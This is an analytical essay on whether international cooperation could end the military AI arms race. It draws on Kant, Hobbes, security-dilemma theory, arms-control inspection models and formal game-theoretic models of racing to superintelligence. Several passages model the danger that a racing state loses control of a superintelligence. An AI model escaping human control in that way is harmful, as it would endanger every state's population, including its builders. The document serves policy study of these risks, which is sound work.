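# Whether Human Cooperation Could End the Military AI Arms Race

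## The argument that humans should work together

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes software that recognises targets or helps officers plan, and weapons that select and attack targets without human help. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine use it or are trying to buy it. Politicians, soldiers and campaigners often call this an arms race, which ordinarily means that two or more states are building up military power mainly in response to one another.

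A common reply is that people should stop fighting each other and work together as one planet, because then nobody would need the weapons. The thought is much older than AI. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Armed forces build AI because they fear other armed forces.
2. That fear comes from conflict between human groups, above all between states.
3. People can end that conflict, or can set it aside when they face a danger that threatens them all.
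4. Therefore, if people cooperated, the race would end.

The word "or" matters because ending a conflict is different from outweighing it. If conflict ended, nobody would have much motive to cheat, and inspectors would have little to do. If a common danger merely outweighs the conflict, the states are still rivals, and each has reason to wonder what the other is building in secret. So the slogan covers three separate proposals.

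The most ambitious proposal is to end conflict itself. States would have to end their current disputes and stop expecting new ones, since a government that expects peace to fail in ten years has reason to keep its weapons programme running today. The peace would have to include every state able to build the weapons. If all this happened, no treaty on AI would be necessary.

A common international authority would take the technology away from the rival powers without settling their disputes. It would own the technology, or hold the sole right to license or forbid it, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The authority would have to be strong enough to make the great powers obey, and someone would have to keep it in check.

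Arms control, an agreement between possible enemies to limit weapons or their use, is the proposal that requires the least goodwill, because the parties need not like or trust each other. They do need to agree on what they are limiting, check each other's compliance (verification), and be able to punish cheating. Arms control is also the proposal most directly threatened by the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

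### From Kant to 2026

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) is the classic statement of the hope of ending conflict. Kant wanted states to adopt republican constitutions, under which the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war must consent to it, and to join a federation of free states. He preferred a federation to a single world state, which he expected to become despotic. He also wanted states to abolish standing armies over time, because he thought that armies ready for war threaten other states and push them to compete in numbers of soldiers.

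In the list above, conflict produces fear and fear produces weapons, but Kant saw that weapons also produce fear, which complicates the argument. Political scientists now speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. If some of the fear comes from the weapons, limiting them might calm an unresolved rivalry, and states need not become friends before they agree to arms control.

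The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 based the case for cooperation on shared danger. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories wrote about the hydrogen bomb as members of a species that might not survive it, and they urged governments to renounce war. They doubted that a ban on the bomb alone would hold once a war began, because each side would immediately start making bombs for fear that the other would do so and win. They still favoured a ban as part of a general reduction in arms, since it would lessen the fear of sudden attack.

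In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, then at the Foundational Research Institute, applied the argument to AI. He expected governments to take over AI development from private firms, and worried that hostility between governments would lead them to skimp on safety. His remedies include all three proposals. He wanted less nationalism, because there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared whose government won. He thought global unification might be the best hope, since a world government with a monopoly on military development would have nobody to race against. He also wanted better arms control in the meantime, because he thought it unwise to rely entirely on a world government.

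He also recorded the main obstacle. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Peter Quaranto (2026), in an essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a contest to "win" at military AI will cost a great deal and may raise the risk of war or calamity. Quaranto concedes that the powerful states oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons and asks them to begin with voluntary safeguards, adopted alone or in pairs. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls in the magazine *Persuasion* for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds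 human ability in nearly every field. Member states would enforce the ban at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside who tried to break it. Miotti appeals to states' self-interest, arguing that no country gains from a technology that could overpower every country's security forces, including its own.

Both writers ask for limits between rivals, without expecting the rivalry to end. Miotti's ban would not cover drones or targeting software. It is this narrow because the appeal to a shared danger is persuasive for a superintelligence that nobody controls, which endangers even the state that built it, while a working targeting system mainly endangers the enemy. With ordinary military AI, the shared danger comes from accidents and runaway escalation, which is a weaker motive for giving up an advantage.

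### What armed forces now do with AI

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), sets up seven projects. One develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes. Another tests ways of fighting with and against AI-equipped forces, a third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a fourth gives three million staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

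These tools had their largest trial in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, and that it helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

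Those strikes did not win the war. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If Feldstein is right, states stand to gain less from the race than they suppose, and would give up less by showing restraint. The Pentagon is nonetheless extending Maven to all its commands.

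Quaranto notes that Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza, and that Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used it to guide swarms of drones over long distances.

China's nearest counterpart to the Hegseth memorandum is the military chapter of its 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, describes its priorities as AI, autonomous systems and the networks that connect them. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.) Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, highlights the addition of "green channels" to speed civilian technology into military use, and reads this as a sign that earlier efforts to do so had disappointed.

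In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to offset American strengths, such as tools for detecting US ships and submarines and for countering US space systems. One was for technology to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

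### Whether this is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, denied that military competition in AI is an arms race. He used a stricter definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign policies, and the growth must come from their military rivalry rather than domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

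Scharre allowed that the United States and China might meet the criteria of comparability and interdependence for an arms race, but not the one on spending. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He added that AI is no more a weapon than electricity is, and that most private investment in it goes to uses other than weapons.

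Total spending has still not met Wallace's test. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026) reports that Chinese military spending rose 7.4 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest rise in a decade but below 10 per cent. It has grown 62 per cent since 2016, or about 5.5 per cent a year. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the defence budget.

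For 2027, however, the US Department of War has requested $1.5 trillion in its budget announcement, a rise of 42 per cent, which would be far over Wallace's threshold. This is only a request, and $350 billion of it is mandatory funding, outside the ordinary annual appropriations, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the accounts its bill covers. The committee calls this the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in US history in real terms, yet puts it at only 3.22 per cent of national income, well under the Cold War average.

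AI's share of the department's budget has clearly grown, but it is hard to say by how much. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reports that the 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That is about 4 per cent of the department's total, compared with Scharre's figure of 0.7 per cent, but it covers a broader category. It also includes $46 billion for a multi-year programme of government computing that Congress was still considering in September.

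The drone figures need similar care. Funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion, a more than two-hundredfold increase on paper. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new sum combines all the department's unmanned programmes and that the group may spend it over five years (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that $16.9 billion of the total would buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion would go on defences against them, and only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy". Even so, Hegseth says he aims to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions.

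Scharre's objection therefore still holds in its strict form, at least until Congress passes something like the 2027 request and China's growth also speeds up. But the case for calling the competition an arms race in the ordinary sense is much stronger than it was in 2021. The PLA is looking to buy ways to counter American strengths, and Hegseth's memorandum refers to "the AI arms race" in an order that the US military build on its lead over its adversaries. The label matters less for the argument about cooperation than it might seem. Scharre himself described the competition as a security dilemma, and warned that it could push armies to cut corners on testing or to automate until war moved faster than humans could control. He advised officials to avoid talk of an AI arms race for that reason.

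### Motives other than fear

Wallace's definition requires that the growth come from rivalry rather than domestic causes. This matters because, to the extent that armies build AI for domestic reasons, peace between states will not stop them.

Some of those reasons are military. Probasco and colleagues found requests for facial and gait recognition and for recovering deleted data, some of them for internal security. They also report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its own officer corps, a concern that is only partly about rivals. In the United States, supporters of drones point out that a machine can hold a dangerous position in place of a soldier.

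The larger reason is commercial. In his memorandum, Hegseth describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and counts on hundreds of billions of dollars of private capital. The Pentagon and the PLA are both trying to get more out of private companies, and so far governments have not taken the technology over, as Tomasik expected they would. AI companies also compete with each other for customers, investors and the prestige of arriving first, and that competition would remain even if Washington and Beijing settled all their disputes. Miotti points to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company first.

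So the first premise is at best half true. Peace would remove a large buyer and much of the urgency, but the firms would keep developing the underlying technology. If the peace looked shaky, a government could turn that technology to military use fairly quickly, and its neighbours would know this.

Defenders of cooperation can reasonably answer that governments are able to restrain firms, and hesitate in large part because they fear a foreign rival. The officers at West Point gave that reason. Tomasik thought that governments might impose moratoria on private developers once they recognised the danger, and that a contest between a few states could be easier to settle than one among a dozen companies.

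Events in 2026 partly support this argument. Under the pressure of rivalry, the US government has pushed firms towards fewer limits. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use" and that his department use models free of company policies that might restrict lawful military applications. The government has also shown that it can stop a firm when it wants to. According to Miotti, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both.

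That episode supports the answer less than it first appears to, because the controls were aimed at foreigners. Rivalry motivated the restraint, even though it is usually the excuse for avoiding restraint. A government with no rival to fear would find it easier to refuse its AI companies, but it would still have to want to, despite the prospect of profits and growth. On the other hand, the answer does not require an end to all conflict. A government needs only to be confident that its rivals are also restraining their own firms, and a limit that each side could check might give it that confidence even if they disagreed about everything else.

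## Why cooperation is said to fail without enforcement

Sceptics doubt that a state can ever be confident that its rival is keeping an agreement. Their oldest authority is the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes thought people had good reason to seek peace, and to give up the freedom to do as they pleased if everyone else did too. But anyone who gave it up alone would be at the mercy of the rest, so people needed a sovereign strong enough to punish promise-breakers. Such punishment is one kind of enforcement, which means any penalty that a central authority or the other parties impose for breaking an agreement.

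Hobbes also doubted that a common danger or goodwill could keep the peace without a sovereign. In Part II of *Leviathan*, he argued that people who unite against a foreign enemy go back to fighting each other once that enemy is gone or some of them come to see it as a friend. He added that if a multitude could keep the peace without a ruler, so could all mankind, and no country would need a government. Anyone who expects states to disarm out of goodwill therefore has to explain why the citizens of each state still need police.

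Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Yet he thought hostility between states caused less misery than individuals suffer without a government, because armed rulers protect their subjects' work. States are also harder to destroy than people, because the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth, while a country whose rival has cheated it usually has time to respond. So by Hobbes's reasoning, the case for a world sovereign is weaker than the case for a national one, unless some weapon lets one state destroy another before it can respond.

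### Trust and temptation

Two simple games show the difference between a lack of trust and a temptation to cheat. In both, two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to restrain a weapons programme or to build. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | B restrains | B builds |
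|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables are identical except that the 5s and 3s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to be the only one armed. In the assurance game, each most wants neither to be armed, and will cooperate if it expects the other to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters wait for the stag, they eat well, but one who runs after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest.

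Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability p. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 5p from restraint and 1 + 2p from building, so restraint is better whenever p is above one-third. Meetings, promises and a record of honesty can all raise p, and so can end the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 1 + 4p from building, so building is better whatever p is. B knows that even if A is certain B will keep its word, A gains 2 by breaking its own.

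Cooperation in the assurance game is much harder when betrayal is disastrous. If a state that restrains itself while the other builds gets −10 instead of 0, p has to be above 85 per cent. Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation drives states to arm more than anything else. He cites the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

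Goodwill can also mean affection, which works differently from trust. Jervis points out that each side benefits twice from cooperation if it also takes satisfaction in seeing the other prosper. With the numbers above, if each state valued a gain to the other at more than two-thirds of the same gain to itself, restraint would be its better choice whatever the other did, and the two would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. This is probably what the appeal to work together as one planet means at its most ambitious, and it could succeed if governments felt this way. But it is hard to name a government that values a rival's gains so highly.

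It is also hard to know which game two governments are playing. Fearon (1998) complains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that most of the work in such theories goes into arguing about what the players prefer, and models of the AI race face the same difficulty. Officials can also misjudge which game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

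### The security dilemma

The security dilemma can lead states to arm against each other even when neither wants anything the other has, because each takes the other's arming as proof of bad intentions. Jervis thinks its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He thinks it also depends on whether the forces a state needs for defence look different from those it would need for an attack.

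| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but rivals may both manage to feel secure |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case. Most leaders expected a short war that whoever struck first would win. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would not have threatened the others. So beliefs about weapons can drive a race as much as the weapons do. If Feldstein's criticism of the Iran war is right, governments may now be overrating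 AI's usefulness for attack in much the same way.

Offensive and defensive forces are usually hard to tell apart. A fort is clearly defensive because it cannot cross a border, but Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, made its attack on Israel possible in 1973. Meserole (2018) explained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that the distinction is even harder to draw with AI. Armies build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems, so a rival cannot be sure how they will use it or how powerful it will become. The same software can identify both invading and defending columns. Meserole suggested that armed forces demonstrate new abilities in public, as China's navy did when it tested more than 50 drones together, because rivals are less alarmed by abilities they have seen than by those they have to guess at. He saw no chance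 of full cooperation between the United States and China, since each was too suspicious to depend on the other's technology.

Military AI is therefore in the top row of the table, but nobody yet knows which column it belongs in. If defence turns out to have the advantage, rivals could both feel fairly safe without a treaty.

States can ease the security dilemma without a world government. Jervis recommends inspections and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. But he warns that inspectors cannot guarantee that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful, because leaders cannot bind their successors. He also warns that a government very alert to the dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they thought Hitler had only limited grievances.

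### Promises that a shift in power would undo

Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) opens with the puzzle that wars recur even though they are costly. The two sides could avoid a war by dividing what is in dispute in the proportions that fighting would probably produce.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two states, A and B, that are dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins otherwise, and the war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so there is always a peaceful division that both prefer. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the value, each side expects 0.4 from fighting and would do better with half the territory.

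Now suppose that by next year A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. B could then expect only 0.08 from a war, and A would have no reason to offer it more. A may sincerely promise today to leave B half the territory forever, but next year A will gain by breaking the promise and nobody will be able to stop it, which is known as a commitment problem. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year from then on. Even if A handed over the whole territory for this year, B would still do better to fight, so long as it values each year at more than about 65 per cent of the one before.

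Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful bargains collapse, and that this mechanism links three kinds of war Fearon had described separately: preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks by states that see an advantage in striking first, and wars over assets such as the Golan Heights that make their holder stronger in the next dispute. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the same reasoning to warn that states may fight pre-emptively before one of them builds superintelligence.

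Better communication does not solve a commitment problem and can make war more likely. Powell writes that in the 1930s Britain and France were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions to find out. War came when Britain grew confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

A treaty that kept power from shifting too fast would remove the motive for a preventive war. But the treaty is a promise, and the side that expects to pull ahead may later gain by breaking it. Hobbes would say that the treaty therefore needs a power strong enough to enforce it.

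### Retaliation in place of a sovereign

Robert Axelrod, Kenneth Oye, Robert Keohane and other political scientists gave the main reply to this pessimism in the 1980s. As Fearon summarises it, states deal with each other repeatedly over the same issues, so each can punish the other's cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. In his example, two powers leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that if it shoots one down, it will lose its own. This works only if governments care enough about the future, and expect enough further dealings, that the threat outweighs what they could gain by cheating today. International institutions can help by making those dealings regular and spreading information about who has cheated.

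The prisoner's dilemma above can express the argument in numbers. Its four payoffs are T (5, for cheating a partner who cooperates), R (3, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for the partner who is cheated). The states play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. The discount factor is low if a government is impatient or expects the relationship to end. If one state cheats, the other takes k rounds to find out and respond, and after that neither ever cooperates again.

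An honest state gets R in every round. A cheat gets T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth the same as a steady T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k per round. Honesty is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So δ must be at least 0.50 if the victim responds after one round, 0.84 if after four rounds, and 0.94 if after twelve.

If a round is a month, a factor of 0.94 means that a government values a benefit a year away at about half its present worth, and most governments are probably at least that patient. A year's delay in catching a cheat therefore need not ruin an agreement when the stakes are this modest. A bigger prize for cheating matters more than the delay, since raising T from 5 to 20 lifts the three thresholds to about 0.89, 0.97 and 0.99.

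The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate once it finds out. A breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by one party to gain a lead before the others can answer, might take that ability away. Suppose that after k rounds the cheat has a probability q of having won for good, in which case it gets 5 in every later round. The condition then becomes δ^k ≥ 1/(2(1 − q)), and the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is as follows:

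| Rounds before a response | No chance of final victory | One chance in four | Even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | none |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | none |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | none |

Once cheating has an even chance of settling the contest, no amount of patience will sustain cooperation. Patience can even encourage cheating. Suppose a secret programme is so expensive that the cheat gets only 1 a round for k rounds, then is certain to win and gets 5 a round afterwards. Cheating is the better choice whenever δ^k is above 1/2, so the far-sighted governments that made the best treaty partners in the ordinary game have the most reason to cheat in this one.

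So the reply applies to some military AI better than to others. The Maven targeting system did not enable the United States to decisively defeat Iran, and a similar lead would hardly enable it to defeat China, which would have time to respond in kind. Superintelligence might be different. Much depends on each technology's response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive.

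Fearon accepts that a long future helps states to enforce an agreement, but points out that it also makes it harder for them to agree on terms in the first place. Suppose states A and B are choosing between two draft treaties. One would give A a payoff of 4 a round and B 2, the other would do the reverse, and without a treaty each gets 1. If A thinks B will eventually give way, it has to weigh some rounds at 1, followed by 4 a round forever, against accepting 2 a round from now on. With a discount factor of 0.5, A would hold out for one round at most. With a factor of 0.94, it would hold out for as many as 17, and B may be making the same calculation.

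Fearon suggests that this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory does. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants a permanent settlement on AI. China and the United States would have equally good reasons to hold out, China against terms that preserved an American lead for decades and the United States against terms that gave the lead away.

### Inspections that reveal too much

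If retaliation depends on detecting cheating, rivals could let each other inspect for it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove that it is not arming by giving its rival enough access. They attribute the rarity of arms control to what else this access would reveal to the rival.

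In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A may respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. Under a deal, B holds back and A makes concessions in return. Let λ be the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, in which case A learns of it at once. Let τ be the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let V be the value that the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, G what B gains if it ends up armed instead of merely punished, and c the cost of trying. A deal that B will not secretly break is possible if

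δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − c.

The left side is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B will lose it by cheating. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost. The more B stands to gain, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman think that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power far more if nobody was supposed to have any. By the same logic, a total ban on military AI would need closer monitoring than a generous limit.

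If inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the repeated game in the table above, an even chance of final victory ruins cooperation because the victim goes on cooperating for k rounds while the cheat pulls ahead. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and would be no worse placed than if there had been no treaty. Both would have saved the cost of the race until then. But Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can expect to arm only modestly in any one period, before its rival can react, and a sudden leap to a decisive weapon would strain that assumption.

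In practice, inspectors learn much more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. If state A is inspecting state B, B must be open enough for A to trust it, but closed enough that A is not tempted to use what it has learned. When A needs more openness than B can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

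This also makes secrecy poor evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman prove in their online appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed even when A already knows B is arming, because openness would weaken B in a conflict.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their most vivid case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Thorough inspections could have shown that the programmes had stopped, and might have prevented the war of 2003. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not have checked either one thoroughly without learning how to get at him. He obstructed inspectors most at those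 sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars, when Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, and in the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over the past two centuries, though this does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. They claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms. Three chosen settings cannot show how large that portion is, but they include the costliest arms race in history.

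The trade-off is mildest for weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, and most military AI is more like a cyber weapon than a warship. They see some hope in better sensors, which let a state monitor its rival from outside, and in neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to believe the inspectors were neutral, which the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq has made harder.

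## What models of the AI race find

Simple game-theory models of trust and temptation leave out the danger that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin the winner of a race as well as the loser. Several theorists argue that this shared danger makes restraint in each state's own interest, so states could stop racing even if their relations did not improve. Others have included the same danger in their models and found that states still race.

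### Hostility in the equations

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presented the first well-known formal model of the AI race. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a less skilled team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

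A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and the chance of disaster is

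1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. Halving the hostility therefore does as much good as halving the number of teams. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when e is 1, 33 per cent when e is 0.75, and nil when e is 0.5. This is the appeal to work together in mathematical form, and it is an encouraging version, because the teams become safe well before they become friends.

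The model also has a less welcome result. Teams that know more about each other's skill, or their own, take greater risks. With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all the teams know each other's skill, the leading team is careless if the runner-up is close behind and careful if the runner-up is far behind. Inspections that showed rivals how close they were could therefore make a race more dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The teams in the model can choose how carefully to race, but they cannot agree to stop.

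### When racing pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, model a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses either a cautious or an accelerated programme. The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

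Let A be the value of winning the race and B the value of coming second, so that A − B is the first-mover advantage. Let x be the chance that a cautious country beats one that races, which is less than one-half. Let c be the harm that both countries suffer if either races, whether from uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

If both are cautious, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that races alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that racing alone pays when

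(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains in the contest by racing against a cautious rival. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared danger, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

Take A = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 1. Between hostile states, second place might be worth only 2, and the gain from racing is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Between friendlier states, where the loser could expect decent treatment and a share of the benefits, it might be worth 8, and the gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The payoffs to one country are then:

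| | Hostile states (B = 2) | Friendlier states (B = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| It races and the rival is cautious | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| It is cautious and the rival races | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Both race | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The friendlier states can still be rivals, as long as they believe that losing would be tolerable. But if one country races, the other does better by racing too (8.0) than by being cautious alone (7.6). Once one is racing, both face the danger whatever the other does, so c does not affect this comparison. Friendlier relations therefore make restraint possible but do not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

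By the same arithmetic, a country should be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c likely to be cautious, which is 40 per cent for the friendlier states. Greater danger can have the same effect as greater friendliness. If c were 2 instead of 1, even the hostile states would be in an assurance game, though each would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other would be cautious.

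Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. In this version, mutual caution is harder to sustain when AGI seems nearer. If the hostile states each settle on one policy for the whole race and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.07 more per round than being the only one to race. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 0.6 more. Caution may not earn more at all, since a country that races may also have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

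The formula makes the questionable assumption that two racers create no more danger than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) tests this assumption for AI that builds better AI. If the risks of two projects add up, and each risk is bad enough to outweigh the benefit to the builder, neither side wants to go ahead whatever the other does. If a second project adds nothing to the risk, the same numbers produce an assurance game, in which each side goes ahead if it expects the other to. So "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to race only if one's own project adds little to the danger. The paper's guess is that the truth lies between these two cases.

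*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, offers a simple test of how likely disaster must be before racing alone is worse than the status quo. Let winning be worth W, disaster −D, and the status quo 0. If the winner loses control with probability q, racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The essay replies to a writer who held that the chance of doom would have to be far above 50 per cent before restraint made sense. That would be true only if winning were at least as good as disaster is bad.

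### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would threaten the United States in three ways if two assumptions common among people who want the country to build it first are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that other states understand this and will act to protect themselves.

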